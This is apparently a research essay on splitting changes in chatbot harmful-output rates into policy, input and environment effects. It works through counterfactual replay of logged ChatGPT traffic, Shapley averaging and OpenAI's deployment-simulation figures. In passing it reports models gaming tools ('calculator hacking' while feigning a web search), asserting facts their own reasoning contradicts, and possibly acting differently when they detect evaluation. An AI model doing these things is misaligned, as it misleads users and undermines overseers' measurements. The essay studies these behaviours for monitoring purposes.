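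Depending on whether the policy or the inputs are changed first, the new requests either account for the whole improvement or raise the harmful-output rate. Using ratios does not remove this disagreement, because the shift raises A's rate and lowers B's.

Chen and colleagues' primality data cover the March and June versions of GPT-4 on both the original and revised tests. The revised test was harder than the original for the March version but easier for the June version.

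Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in medical data. They compared hospital deaths among men and women in intensive care, using 139 subsets of one dataset and five statistical models. At least one part of the split changed sign depending on the order in 27 subsets with linear regression, and in 76 with TabPFN, a pretrained transformer. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, so most could be noise. In one subset, patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher among men. The men's condition on admission added 2.1 points to this gap when the split used the women's relation between condition and death, but subtracted 0.7 points when it used the men's relation, though the second figure could easily be zero.

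The study shows that reversals occur in ordinary data, even with flexible models. It is weaker evidence of how common they are, since the subsets come from a single dataset. For harmful outputs, the risk of a reversal should be greatest when a release fixes one kind of failure and introduces another, because different requests are then difficult for the old and new policies.

### Requests the old policy never received

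Everything so far assumes that someone can fill in the missing cells. If the old policy is no longer available, its logs can't supply a rate for new kinds of request. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, propose a split for old and new inputs that overlap only in part. They construct a shared distribution S, which gives most weight to inputs that are common in both periods. If p(x) and q(x) are the old and new shares of input x, its weight in S is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The change then has three parts:

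[R(π_old, S) − R(π_old, D_old)] + [R(π_new, S) − R(π_old, S)] + [R(π_new, D_new) − R(π_new, S)].

The middle part is the policy effect, measured only on the kinds of inputs that both policies have handled. The outer parts are the input effects of moving from the old inputs to the shared ones, and from the shared ones to the new. To estimate them, the analyst trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and gives more weight to inputs that are hard to classify. In the chatbot example, S contains about 1.3% borderline requests, and the parts are +3.34, −3.66 and +5.29. The policy effect lies between the earlier −2.99 and −4.98 because the mix of requests in S lies between the old and new mixes.

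Cai and colleagues tested the method on a fixed model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. What changes there is how people's features relate to employment, and this relation takes the place of the policy. They built the shifts themselves, so they knew what the split ought to find. The figures are percentage points of lost accuracy, with standard errors of roughly one point or less:

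| Trained on → tested on | From training cases to shared cases | Changed relation | From shared cases to new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia → Maryland, education left out | 0.8 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
| People aged 25 or under → all ages | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 |
| Mostly people aged 25 or under → all ages | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 |

The method attributed most of the loss to the correct cause each time. In the West Virginia row, though, the loss appears as a changed relation because people in Maryland are more educated on average and neither the model nor the split had data on education. The split can therefore attribute the effect of harder requests to the policy, as standardisation does when strata are coarse.

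The way inputs are described can change the split even when the total drop is about the same. Cai and colleagues compared two satellite image classifiers that each lost about 7 points of accuracy on later images, and described the images by each classifier's own learned features. For the standard classifier, nearly all of the loss fell in the input parts. For the other, which was trained to give old and new images similar features, 5.3 points were attributed to a changed relation between features and labels.

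An entirely new kind of request gets no weight in S. Any harm it leads to is counted in the last input part, even if the old policy would have refused every such request and the new policy clearly caused the harm. If old and new inputs don't overlap at all, the split isn't valid.

### Averaging over the orders

An analyst who has all the cells and doesn't want to choose an order can average over the possible orders. The *Shapley value*, from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players in a game, does this for any number of causes. The analyst switches the causes from old to new one at a time, records how much the rate moves with each switch, and averages each cause's effect over every order. With two causes there are two orders, so the policy's share is (−2.99 − 4.98)/2 = −3.985 and the inputs' share is (9.95 + 7.96)/2 = +8.955.

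For n causes, let v(T) be the rate when the causes in set T are new and the rest are old. The share of cause j is

φ_j = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over all sets T that leave out j. This requires 2ⁿ cells. Suppose the operator also adopts a stricter grader in the second month, which flags 50% more outputs of every type. There are now eight cells and six orders, and the observed rate goes from 14.95 to 29.88. The averages are −5.06 for policy, +11.11 for inputs and +8.88 for the grader. The policy's credit has grown from 3.985 to 5.06, although it treats every request as before, because in half of the orders the grader has already inflated the rate that the policy then cuts. The ratios are still 0.8 and 1.67, with 1.5 for the grader.

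Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, applied this averaging to changes in data. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. It treats each variable's dependence on its direct causes as a separate mechanism and swaps old mechanisms for new ones in every order. In simulations with known answers, the shares of the change it assigned to each mechanism were almost exactly right when the mechanisms were learned by linear regression. With boosted decision trees, a more flexible method, the errors grew with the size of the change. However, the effects of the simulated causes simply added up, so every order would have given the same answer. The simulations therefore mainly test how well the mechanisms can be learned rather than the averaging.

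They also applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census, to explain why men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000. The method attributed nearly all of the gap to differences in occupation among people with the same education. This result is plausible, but it can't be checked against a known answer, and a wrong graph would give wrong shares.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain a change in a model's average error between two settings, which is closer to a change in the harmful-output rate. Its method estimates the missing cells by reweighting cases from the old setting, so every case in the new setting must also have been possible in the old one. In one test, a model was trained to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the American Midwest and then applied to four in the South. The researchers had removed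 some older patients from the Midwestern data, and the method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they added older patients and retrained the model, the increase shrank by 36.6%.

This shows that the method can detect a cause that was introduced deliberately. It doesn't confirm the 29.5% share, because the correct share is unknown and retraining a model is a different intervention from changing the ages of its patients. A Shapley share is a poor predictor of what a particular fix will achieve.

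In *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022) studied the average number of ads matched to a search on Microsoft's Bing, a measure with the same structure as a harmful-output rate. It is each query category's share of searches times the ads matched per search in that category, summed over about 250 categories. They could not use replay because the matching algorithm took a lot of computation to run and the logs held only a daily snapshot of the ads. They instead trained a model to predict the number of matches in each category from advertisers' demand and the number of searches. To estimate a counterfactual for a given day, they changed the model's inputs and kept that day's prediction error, so that the estimate applied to that day rather than an average day.

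On 4 December 2021 the measure was only about 1% above its level a week earlier. According to the split, changes in ad demand had raised it by 6.5% and changes in searches had lowered it by 5.6%. Two large, opposing effects can leave a rate nearly flat, and an operator that investigates only when its rate moves will miss them.

It is less clear how far to trust those two numbers. Sharma, Li and Jiao tested their method in simulations where two categories were altered and they knew which one mattered more. The method ranked that category first almost every time when ad demand had changed, but only 70% to 80% of the time when search volume had changed. None of the simpler methods did better than 50%. In the real data, the shares added up to within 0.1 percentage points of the observed change on every day they examined. That is a useful check on the calculation, but the shares in an incorrect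 split can also add up to the observed change.

### Which split for which question

The main objection to averaging is that the average isn't a quantity anyone wanted to know. The −3.985 is not the difference between any two of the four cells. Quintero and colleagues add that when the two orders have opposite signs, the average combines two questionable quantities and hides the difference in sign. The switch from A to B is close to the worst case. The change in requests would have raised A's rate by 90 and lowered B's by 90, but the average attributes −90 to the policy and zero to the inputs, so a reader would conclude that the change in requests had made no difference.

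Defenders of averaging reply that any single order is arbitrary. Budhathoki and colleagues justify the Shapley value as the only rule that adds up to the total, treats causes with equal effects equally, gives nothing to a cause without effect, and stays consistent when two measures are added. Zhang and colleagues prove that swapping old and new only reverses the signs. Adding up to the total is a weak argument for averaging, because every single order does that too. Equal treatment is a better argument. A company that wants credit for its new policy will prefer −4.98 and a critic will prefer −2.99, and averaging prevents either from choosing the order to suit the conclusion.

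The objection is also slightly overstated when there are only two causes. Because R is a weighted average over inputs, the mean of the policy's effects on old and new traffic equals its effect on an equal blend of the two. On that blend, which has 1.5% borderline requests, the new policy lowers the rate by 3.985. An operator could run this test, and if the two months had equal traffic, it would be the natural one for a report covering both.

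The average becomes harder to defend with more causes, because it depends on how the analyst lists them. Suppose the new policy consists of a retrained model and a filter, and either alone would have achieved the whole 20% cut. The policy gets −3.985 if the analyst counts it as one cause. If the analyst counts the model and the filter separately, they get −1.83 each, or −3.65 together. The input part then falls from 8.955 to 8.62, even though the system and its users are the same under both counts.

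The better course is to publish all four cells, from which readers can compute any split they like. This goes a little further than the advice of Quintero and colleagues, who recommend always reporting both orders. In their example of two hospitals, they doubt that the two directions even correspond to different policy questions. For a policy that replaces another at a known date, the questions do differ:

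| Question | Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| How would the new policy have changed last month's rate? | Policy effect on old inputs | −2.99 |
| How much harm does the new policy prevent on this month's requests? | Policy effect on new inputs | −4.98 |
| How would the rate have moved without the release? | Input effect under the old policy | +9.95 |
| How much higher is the new policy's rate than on last month's requests? | Input effect under the new policy | +7.96 |
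| How much did the change in requests alter the policy's effect? | Interaction | −1.99 |
| How would the new policy change the rate on an equal blend of both months' requests? | Shapley share of the policy | −3.985 |
| By what factor does the new policy change the rate? | Ratio | 0.8 on either month's requests |

Before a release, only the new policy's effect on old inputs is available, and it is the right basis for a decision if traffic is likely to stay the same. To explain a change that has already happened, changing the inputs first is usually more useful. Singh and colleagues use this order throughout. It gives the rise due to harder inputs, +9.95, and then the new policy's effect for current users, −4.98, and it needs only one counterfactual cell. The +9.95 shows what would have happened without the release only if users would have sent the same requests anyway. If the new policy caused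 part of the shift, for instance by prompting people to reword requests it refused, that part should be attributed to the policy, but the four cells cannot separate it out.

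## Replaying logged traffic under a different policy

Replay estimates the missing cells by experiment. Both policies answer the same logged inputs, so a difference between their harmful-output rates cannot come from a change in what users asked.

### The procedure

Williams and colleagues describe the form of replay that OpenAI used on ChatGPT conversations. Adapted to attribution, it has five steps:

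1. Choose user messages at random from the logs of a stated period, and keep each one together with everything that came before it in the conversation. Each of these is a prefix.
2. Cut off the logged reply and everything after it. Store the logged reply separately, since it supplies the production rate.
3. Have the chosen policy write a new reply to each prefix, in an environment as close to production as possible.
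4. Grade the logged replies and the new ones with one frozen grader, which labels only the last reply in each conversation.
5. Compare the two policies' rates of harmful replies on the same prefixes.

Choosing messages at random, rather than conversations, gives every assistant turn the same chance of being sampled. A conversation with 40 user messages is then 40 times as likely to supply a prefix as a conversation with one, so the result matches a per-turn rate.

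The grader has to stay the same because a change in grading standard can be mistaken for a change in policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported in April that 86.8% of GPT-5.5's replies to a set of difficult hate prompts were acceptable. It attributed the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's rules allow. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a score of 100% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had merged its hate and harassment tests by then, and it always tests the latest version of each model, so the jump could have several causes and is poor evidence that GPT-5.5 improved.

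For step 5, comparing the new policy's replay with a replay of the old policy is more reliable than comparing it with the old policy's production rate. Using the production rate requires only one replay, but it mixes the policy effect with other differences between replay and production, such as how tools behave. The GPT-5.6 card compares two replays. To remove "confounders in our pipeline", OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer prefixes from GPT-5.5's traffic. Only two differences were statistically significant. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed replies about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold for each category and did not correct for testing several categories at once, so one of the two could easily be a false alarm.

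A replay measures only the parts of the policy that the operator reruns. OpenAI said that its replays of GPT-5.5 on ChatGPT traffic tested the model without the other safeguards used in production, so it expected real rates to be lower. To measure a new filter's effect, an operator has to run the replay with the filter on. Otherwise the filter's effect is counted as part of the environment gap, the difference between a same-model replay and production.

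### Forward and backward replay

Forward replay runs the new policy on old inputs, and backward replay runs the old policy on new inputs. Each fills one of the two cells that production logs can't supply:

| | Old inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Old policy** | Production, or same-model replay | Backward replay: R(π_old, D_new) |
| **New policy** | Forward replay: R(π_new, D_old) | Production, or same-model replay |

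Unlike a forward replay, a backward replay is possible only after users have sent requests to the new policy. It also requires a working copy of the old policy, including its system prompt, filters and tools as well as the model. Even then, some new prefixes may contain things the old policy was never built to handle, such as results from a tool added in the new release. The old policy's replies to those prefixes are weak evidence of how it would have done in practice, because it would never have received them.

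OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 as an internal coding agent combined the two directions. OpenAI took prefixes from a mix of its employees' sessions with GPT-5.4 and with a nearly final GPT-5.5, and had both models continue all of them. GPT-5.4's continuations of GPT-5.5 sessions were backward replays. GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned in several categories, though nearly all the cases were low severity, and both models reached the second-highest severity level in 0.01% of cases. These results give the policy effect on a mix of old and new inputs. Splitting them by which model the prefix came from would fill all four cells, and OpenAI could then calculate the policy effect in either order.

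### From search ads to chatbots

Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012; journal version 2013) asked how a system would have performed if a different model had been running when the logs were made. Their paper, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, studies the ads on Microsoft's search engine Bing. Their simplest example is an image-recognition program. To find out how a new program would have done, one runs it on the stored images and compares its answers with the correct ones.

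They say this works only if the analyst knows every step on every causal path from the part that changes to the measured outcome. The image program meets this condition because the only steps are the program itself and the comparison with the correct answer. A change in how ads are chosen doesn't meet it if the analyst wants to know how many ads people would have clicked, because one step is a person's decision, which no one can rerun.

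For clicks, Bottou and colleagues therefore randomly raised and lowered the minimum score that an ad needed for a prominent position instead, on 22 million result pages over five weeks. To estimate what a lower minimum would have done, they gave more weight to the pages that happened to get a low one. When they ran a separate slice of traffic with the minimum cut by about 18%, the measured results closely matched the estimates.

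"Replay" also has a narrower meaning. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) used the word for a test of programs that choose news stories for Yahoo's front page. Yahoo had logged visits in which it picked the story at random. The new program chose a story for each visit, and the test kept only the visits where its choice matched the logged one, because the log showed only whether the reader clicked on the story Yahoo had picked. With 20 stories, about one visit in 20 is kept. This gives an unbiased estimate if visits are independent, but it would be impractical for a chatbot, which would almost never repeat the logged reply word for word.

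A chatbot operator has an easier task because the harm is in the reply itself. The measurement depends on the model, the filters, the tools and the grader, most of which the operator controls, and not on the user's reaction. The operator can therefore discard the logged reply, generate a new one and grade it, much as one would test the image program. Measuring what users did after reading the reply, or how the rest of the conversation went, would raise the same problem the Bing researchers faced. They limited their question to performance "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", and a replay of single replies has the same limit.

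In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll of OpenAI published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*. OpenAI then included replay estimates in its system cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and still called the method experimental in the GPT-5.5 card. In their June 2026 paper, Williams and colleagues refine the misalignment categories from the December work, cite the Bing study as a precedent and call the method "deployment simulation".

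The paper aimed to forecast harm rather than attribute it. In announcing it, Williams and colleagues wrote that safety evaluations "should be forecasts with post-release scorecards". The forecast for a new model is the rate in a forward replay, and the scorecard compares it with production after the release. A forecast can still be good if the replay environment makes the rate too low and the old prefixes make it too high, because the two errors partly cancel. An attribution has to estimate each part of the change separately, so cancelling errors don't help. It also needs at least one replay on the new prefixes, which a forecaster can't have before the release and doesn't strictly need afterwards.

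Williams and colleagues ran such replays to find out where their forecasts went wrong. Their published rates are therefore enough for an attribution, although they didn't present one.

### Why hateful output tripled between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

The replay rates for hateful output make it possible to split the rise in ChatGPT's production rate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1:

| Hateful replies per 100,000 turns | GPT-5's prefixes | GPT-5.1's prefixes |
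|---|---|---|
| **Replay with GPT-5** | 12.2 | no figure |
| **Replay with GPT-5.1** | 20.2 | 37.9 |
| **Production** | 11.4 (GPT-5) | 38.0 (GPT-5.1) |

On GPT-5's prefixes, GPT-5.1 wrote 8.0 more hateful replies per 100,000 than GPT-5 did. This is the policy effect on the old inputs. GPT-5.1 then wrote 17.7 more on its own prefixes than on GPT-5's, which is the input effect under the new policy. The rest is the change in the environment gap. Production was 0.8 below the replay for GPT-5 and 0.1 above it for GPT-5.1, a change of 0.9. Together these account for the whole rise:

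38.0 − 11.4 = (20.2 − 12.2) + (37.9 − 20.2) + [(38.0 − 37.9) − (11.4 − 12.2)] = 8.0 + 17.7 + 0.9 = 26.6.

The replays directly support attributing less than a third of the 26.6 to the new model, whereas a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute all of it. The forecast of 20.2 for GPT-5.1 was correct in direction but only about half the eventual rate, and the input effect of 17.7 accounts for nearly all of the shortfall.

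Williams and colleagues do not publish this split. It comes from subtracting their rates and relies on an inference about what two of those rates represent. For each pair of successive models, their table lists two simulated rates without stating which prefixes each one used. The second must be the forward replay, because for GPT-5.4 it matches the forecast they report elsewhere. The first is most likely a same-model replay. For hate, the first simulated rate in the comparison of GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.2 is 37.9 for GPT-5.1, but the earlier comparison gives that model 20.2, so the two rates must come from different prefixes or different runs. The 37.9 also isn't simply the production rate, because the corresponding figures for harassment differ (34.2 and 70.4). Anyone relying on the split should still check this reading against the bar charts in the paper's appendix, which show the individual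 replay runs.

The split also assumes that OpenAI ran all three replays through the same pipeline. The 37.9 comes from a different comparison than the other two rates, and any change to the pipeline between the two comparisons would look like an effect of the prefixes. OpenAI has made such changes before. It revised its pipeline so much before the GPT-5.6 card that it could no longer check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against production.

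We can use these rates to calculate the effects in only one order, with the policy changing first. The other order requires a backward replay of GPT-5 on GPT-5.1's prefixes, and it could give a noticeably different answer. GPT-5.1's prefixes were about 1.9 times as difficult for GPT-5.1 as GPT-5's were. If they were also 1.9 times as difficult for GPT-5, its rate on them would be about 23, and the policy effect on the new inputs would be about 15 instead of 8.

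Chance adds further uncertainty. If each replay covered about 200,000 turns, the standard error is roughly 4.0 for the policy part and 5.4 for the prefix part. That sample size is an assumption, but it fits the smallest rates in the table. The paper adds half a case to every count, so one and two cases in 200,000 would appear as 0.75 and 1.25 per 100,000, close to the 0.7 and 1.3 it lists for extremism.

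The policy part is then about two standard errors from zero and the prefix part more than three, so both are probably real increases. It is much less certain that the prefixes contributed more than the policy, because both parts depend on the 20.2. If chance made that figure too low, the policy part is too small and the prefix part too large by the same amount. The difference between the parts is 9.7, with a standard error of about 8.1. The change in the environment gap has a standard error of about 7, so the close match between replay and production in this category is partly luck.

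These errors are calculated as if all replies were independent. If several prefixes came from the same conversation, the true errors would be larger. Having two models answer the same prefix would tend to make the error of the policy part smaller, though probably not by much. When OpenAI accounted for similar pairing in checking its GPT-5.5 replay against production, its error bounds hardly changed.

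The same subtraction works for the other kinds of disallowed content, on the same assumptions. It gives very different answers from one category to the next:

| Change per 100,000 turns | Production | Policy | Prefixes | Environment gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hate, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1** | +26.6 | +8.0 | +17.7 | +0.9 |
| **Hate, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2** | −20.2 | −10.3 | −13.3 | +3.4 |
| **Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1** | −15.5 | −11.8 | +0.5 | −4.2 |
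| **Harassment, GPT-5 to GPT-5.1** | +38.4 | +11.1 | −4.4 | +31.7 |
| **Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2** | +35.7 | −18.4 | +62.5 | −8.4 |

For help with violent wrongdoing, most of the fall seems to come from the new model. For harassment, most of the rise is in the environment gap, so the replays leave it largely unexplained. For sexual content, GPT-5.2 produced a third less than GPT-5.1 on GPT-5.1's prefixes, yet its rate in production rose by two-thirds. If the pipeline stayed the same, GPT-5.2 was safer on identical inputs but received much more difficult ones in production.

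### Turns that the model wrote

Part of the prefix effect of 17.7 may be an indirect effect of the new model, because a prefix includes the model's own earlier replies. GPT-5.1 wrote most of the assistant turns in its prefixes, and GPT-5 wrote those in the older ones. The rest may reflect a change in users, who perhaps started asking for more hateful material in November 2025.

Suppose a user asks for a joke about an ethnic group and then writes "another one". The second message is harmless if the first reply was harmless, but if the first reply was a hateful joke, the message asks for more hate and the model has an example to follow. Users who get what they wanted may also continue for longer, and each further message gives the conversation another chance to enter the sample.

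An invented example shows how this affects the split. A service has 100,000 conversations a month, each with two user messages, and users write the same messages in both months. The old policy produces 10 harmful first replies and the new one produces 20. Under either policy, a harmful first reply leads to a harmful second reply 80% of the time, and a harmless first reply never does.

| | Harmful first replies | Harmful second replies | Rate per 100,000 turns |
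|---|---|---|---|
| **Old policy in production** | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| **New policy on old prefixes** | 20 | 8 | 14 |
| **New policy in production** | 20 | 16 | 18 |

The forward replay finds only 8 harmful second replies because the old policy wrote the first replies in those prefixes. The split therefore attributes 5 of the 9 additional harmful replies to the policy and 4 to the prefixes, although the new policy caused all 9. A prefix effect combines the exogenous shift in inputs, which would have happened anyway, with the induced shift, which the policy caused. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) likewise treats the input shift that any release will cause as a major concern, especially if users adapt to what the new model can do.

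The hate figures fit this explanation. GPT-5.1 was more prone to hateful replies than GPT-5 on the same prefixes, and the prefixes from its own conversations were harder. GPT-5.2 was less prone to them than GPT-5.1, and the prefixes became easier again. But a topic in the news for a few weeks could have produced the same pattern, and so could an unlucky sample of GPT-5.1's conversations, since both comparisons use that sample.

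The other categories give the explanation little support. If model-written turns were the main cause of prefix effects, the policy part and the prefix part should usually have the same sign. They do in 8 of 18 cases, which cover nine kinds of disallowed content and the two releases for which the subtraction is possible. This is a weak test, because chance errors in the forward replay push the two parts in opposite directions, and many of the effects are tiny. Williams and colleagues also tried simulating several turns instead of one, which should have improved their forecasts if the new model's earlier replies mattered a lot. They found no meaningful improvement, but describe these experiments as preliminary and give no results by category. An effect confined to hate, where the forecast for GPT-5.1 was off by almost half, might not show up in an average over 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

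### Using only first turns

An operator can remove model-written turns by sampling only the first message of each conversation. The prefix then contains only the user's message and whatever the operator placed before it. In the invented example, the new policy produces 20 harmful replies per 100,000 first turns on either month's prefixes, and the old policy produces 10. The prefix effect is therefore zero, so the split correctly attributes the whole rise to the policy.

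Applying this method to GPT-5.1 would help show the source of the 17.7. If users' first messages to GPT-5.1 were also much more difficult than those to GPT-5, the cause was probably a change in who was using ChatGPT or what they wanted. If the first messages were about equally difficult, the increase arose within conversations, from GPT-5.1's earlier replies and users' responses to them.

But a first-turn sample leaves out a lot of harm, such as 16 of the new policy's 36 harmful replies in the invented example. It is likely to miss a larger share of harms that build up gradually, such as encouraging a delusion or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI runs separate tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, using simulated users over many turns, because some problems may appear only in long exchanges. If a policy improved on first turns but got worse by the thirtieth,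 a first-turn replay would show only the improvement. The operator should therefore report both the first-turn split and the split for all turns.

The policy has some influence on first turns too. Bottou and colleagues modeled Bing as a chain in which the ads a person sees and clicks on one page affect their next search. Chatbot users similarly learn from earlier conversations what the system will do, and some chatbots carry notes between conversations. Restricting the sample to users' first conversations after a release would reduce this influence, but those conversations may not be typical of later ones.

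Another option is to keep all of the user's messages and have the new policy rewrite every assistant turn in order. However, the user's later messages still respond to the old policy's replies. If a user wrote "that's too mild" about a harmless joke and the new policy replaced that joke with a hateful one, the user would appear to be asking for something even worse, which they never did.

Restricting the sample to first turns works poorly for coding agents. A single task can involve hundreds of tool calls, so the model's own actions and their results make up most of a typical prefix, and most of what could go wrong happens after the first turn. Drawing prefixes from both models' sessions, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.5, at least ensures that neither model is judged only on work the other began.

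## What a replay must get right

The replays that attribute eight extra hateful replies per 100,000 turns to GPT-5.1 are reliable only to the extent that they resemble the real deployments. They depend on five assumptions. The log must contain everything the model saw, the replay environment must behave like production, and the sampled conversations must represent the traffic being studied. The model must also not behave differently because it detects a test, and the operator must still be able to run the old policy. OpenAI's published replays provide some evidence on each assumption, and the replay environment has caused the most problems.

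### Everything the model saw

A log of the visible conversation leaves out the system prompt in use at the time, uploaded files, and the results of web searches and other tools. If an operator tightens the system prompt halfway through a month and then replays the whole month with the later prompt, the old model will look safer in the first half than it was, and the replay will understate how much its successor improved.

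Some inputs that affect a response are not in the conversation. ChatGPT restricts sexual content and gore more strictly for users it believes may be under 18, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another safeguard, "safety context", which combines warning signs across conversations. A log with only the text of one conversation includes neither the age flag nor the safety context. Replaying a 15-year-old's request without the age flag would test a more permissive system than the one that answered it.

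OpenAI strips identifying details from conversations before replaying them, which also alters the input. In April it reported an apparent rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in fabricated facts, meaning statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. OpenAI suspected that de-identification was producing false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. For example, a user might ask for a letter to a client whose name has been replaced with a placeholder, and the model might note in its reasoning that the name is missing and then invent one. A model that did this more often than its predecessor would look less honest on the altered inputs, which users never sent.

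An operator can avoid most of these problems by saving the exact input the model received, along with the versions of the system prompt and filters. Where privacy rules require edits, the operator could replay a small set of conversations from consenting users through both models, with and without the edits. The edits bias the estimated policy effect only if they change one model's harmful-output rate more than the other's.

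The operator has to leave out inputs it cannot reconstruct. For its coding agents, OpenAI sampled about 120,000 employee sessions, all from traffic for which it had the full state of the code. This restriction makes the inputs more complete but the sample less representative, since sessions with incomplete records may differ from the rest.

### The environment gap

A model can receive the right input and still answer differently in a replay. The replay may use other sampling software, a tool may be missing, or a web search may return today's pages instead of last March's. Williams and colleagues separate this problem from changes in the inputs. Write r(X → Y) for the rate when model X answers prefixes from model Y's deployment, and r(X) for X's rate in production. They forecast GPT-5.4's rates from GPT-5.2's prefixes, which gives three errors:

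| | Rates compared | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Environment error** | r(5.4 → 5.4) and r(5.4) | Replay or production |
| **Prefix error** | r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4 → 5.4) | Old or new prefixes |
| **Full forecast error** | r(5.4 → 5.2) and r(5.4) | Both |

Each error is the larger rate divided by the smaller. The environment contributed most to the largest errors, which somewhat surprised the researchers. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. They suspect that this remaining error came mainly from using different sampling software from production, which they say they have since corrected.

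The worst case was calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The replay forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the rate in production was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Since the prefixes can explain a factor of 2.5 at most, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. GPT-5.2's production rate had been 11.0, so the rate more than tripled with GPT-5.4. An analyst who compared the forecast with GPT-5.2's production rate would have concluded that GPT-5.4 had cut the behaviour by 85%.

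Harassment is an example of how such a gap affects an attribution. The production rate rose from 32.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5 to 70.4 under GPT-5.1, while what appear to be same-model replays gave rates of 27.5 and 34.2. The gap between production and replay therefore widened by 31.7, from 4.5 to 36.2, which is 83% of the rise in the production rate. The widening is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 200,000 turns in each sample its standard error would be about 9.

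The replays did not trace the 31.7 to either the policy or the inputs, but either could account for some of it. If GPT-5.1 ran in production with a system prompt that the replay lacked, and that prompt made harassment more likely, the missing cases are a policy effect. If the log omitted something that users had supplied, they may be an input effect. An attribution should list the 31.7 as unexplained rather than divide it between the policy and the inputs.

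Comparing two replays cancels the gap between replay and production only if that gap is the same for both policies. If the replay lowers both rates by 5 per 100,000, their difference is still right. Their ratio is right if the replay halves both rates, but the difference is then half what it should be. Neither condition held for harassment, where the replay rate was 86% of the production rate for GPT-5 and 49% for GPT-5.1. An operator therefore needs a same-model replay for each policy it compares. The new policy can't have one before release because it has no production traffic yet. Accordingly, OpenAI's July card reports the check for GPT-5.5 but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

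The choice between production and replay as the baseline can change the verdict on a model. In *GPT 5.5*, the blogger thezvi saw some deceptive behaviours rise and others improve greatly in OpenAI's April figures, but judged the result "a wash overall" when comparing GPT-5.5 with the replay of GPT-5.4.

To decide whether a gap is larger than chance would produce, OpenAI uses a simple approximation. Let R be the replay rate divided by the production rate, with k_sim and k_prod harmful cases behind them. If the true rates are equal, about 90% of values of ln R should fall within

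±1.645 · √(1/k_sim + 1/k_prod).

With 11 cases in each sample, the two rates can differ by a factor of 2 and stay within these limits. If each sample held 200,000 turns, there would be about 68 cases of harassment under GPT-5.1 in one and 141 in the other. The limit would then be a factor of 1.3, but the rates differ by a factor of 2.1.

In July, the GPT-5.5 same-model replay had a median error of 1.2×, mostly consistent with noise. This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems, because the rates that Williams and colleagues published for nine kinds of disallowed content and three earlier models also imply a median of about 1.2× for what appear to be same-model replays. Those earlier replays failed badly in a few categories, which the median does not show.

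Rates from different versions of a replay pipeline are not comparable either. In April OpenAI forecast about 56 harassing replies per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5. It then changed the pipeline substantially and switched to newer prefixes. In July it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol and found no significant difference from GPT-5.5 in that category, so its new estimate for GPT-5.5 must have been far below 56. Comparing the April and July figures directly would misleadingly suggest that the new model reduced harassment by about 85%.

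### Control replays

Language models often answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A *control replay* measures how much this variation affects the results by repeating a replay with the same policy, prefixes and environment. Any difference between the two runs is noise, whereas the difference between a same-model replay and production also includes the environment gap.

Replays can differ substantially from the original even when nothing is changed. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models play Werewolf, a party game with hidden roles. They saved the state of 30 games at the start of each game day, then replayed the days with one player's messages reworded. In control replays with no rewording, 14.2% of the other players' votes and 9.3% of night-time actions differed from the original game. Simplifying a player's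 language changed a further 2.1% of votes, with a margin of error that includes zero. Without the controls, they might have attributed changes in about 16% of votes to the wording.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, argue for a second kind of control. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence instead, it changed its answer to 14.1%. The gender swap therefore had no detectable effect beyond the model's general sensitivity to wording. An operator could use the same comparison to check whether de-identification, by replacing names with placeholders, changes harm labels more often than meaning-preserving edits of the same length do.

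Both studies count individual decisions that changed. A harm rate is steadier, because changes in opposite directions cancel. Suppose two control runs over 200,000 prefixes produce 40 and 46 harmful replies, and only 15 prefixes led to harm in both. Then 25 prefixes led to harm only in the first run and 31 only in the second, so 56 labels changed, but the totals differ by only 6. If the prefixes are independent, the standard error of that difference is √56, or about 7.5. If a new policy produced 6 more harmful replies than the old one in the same setup, that would be no evidence that it was worse.

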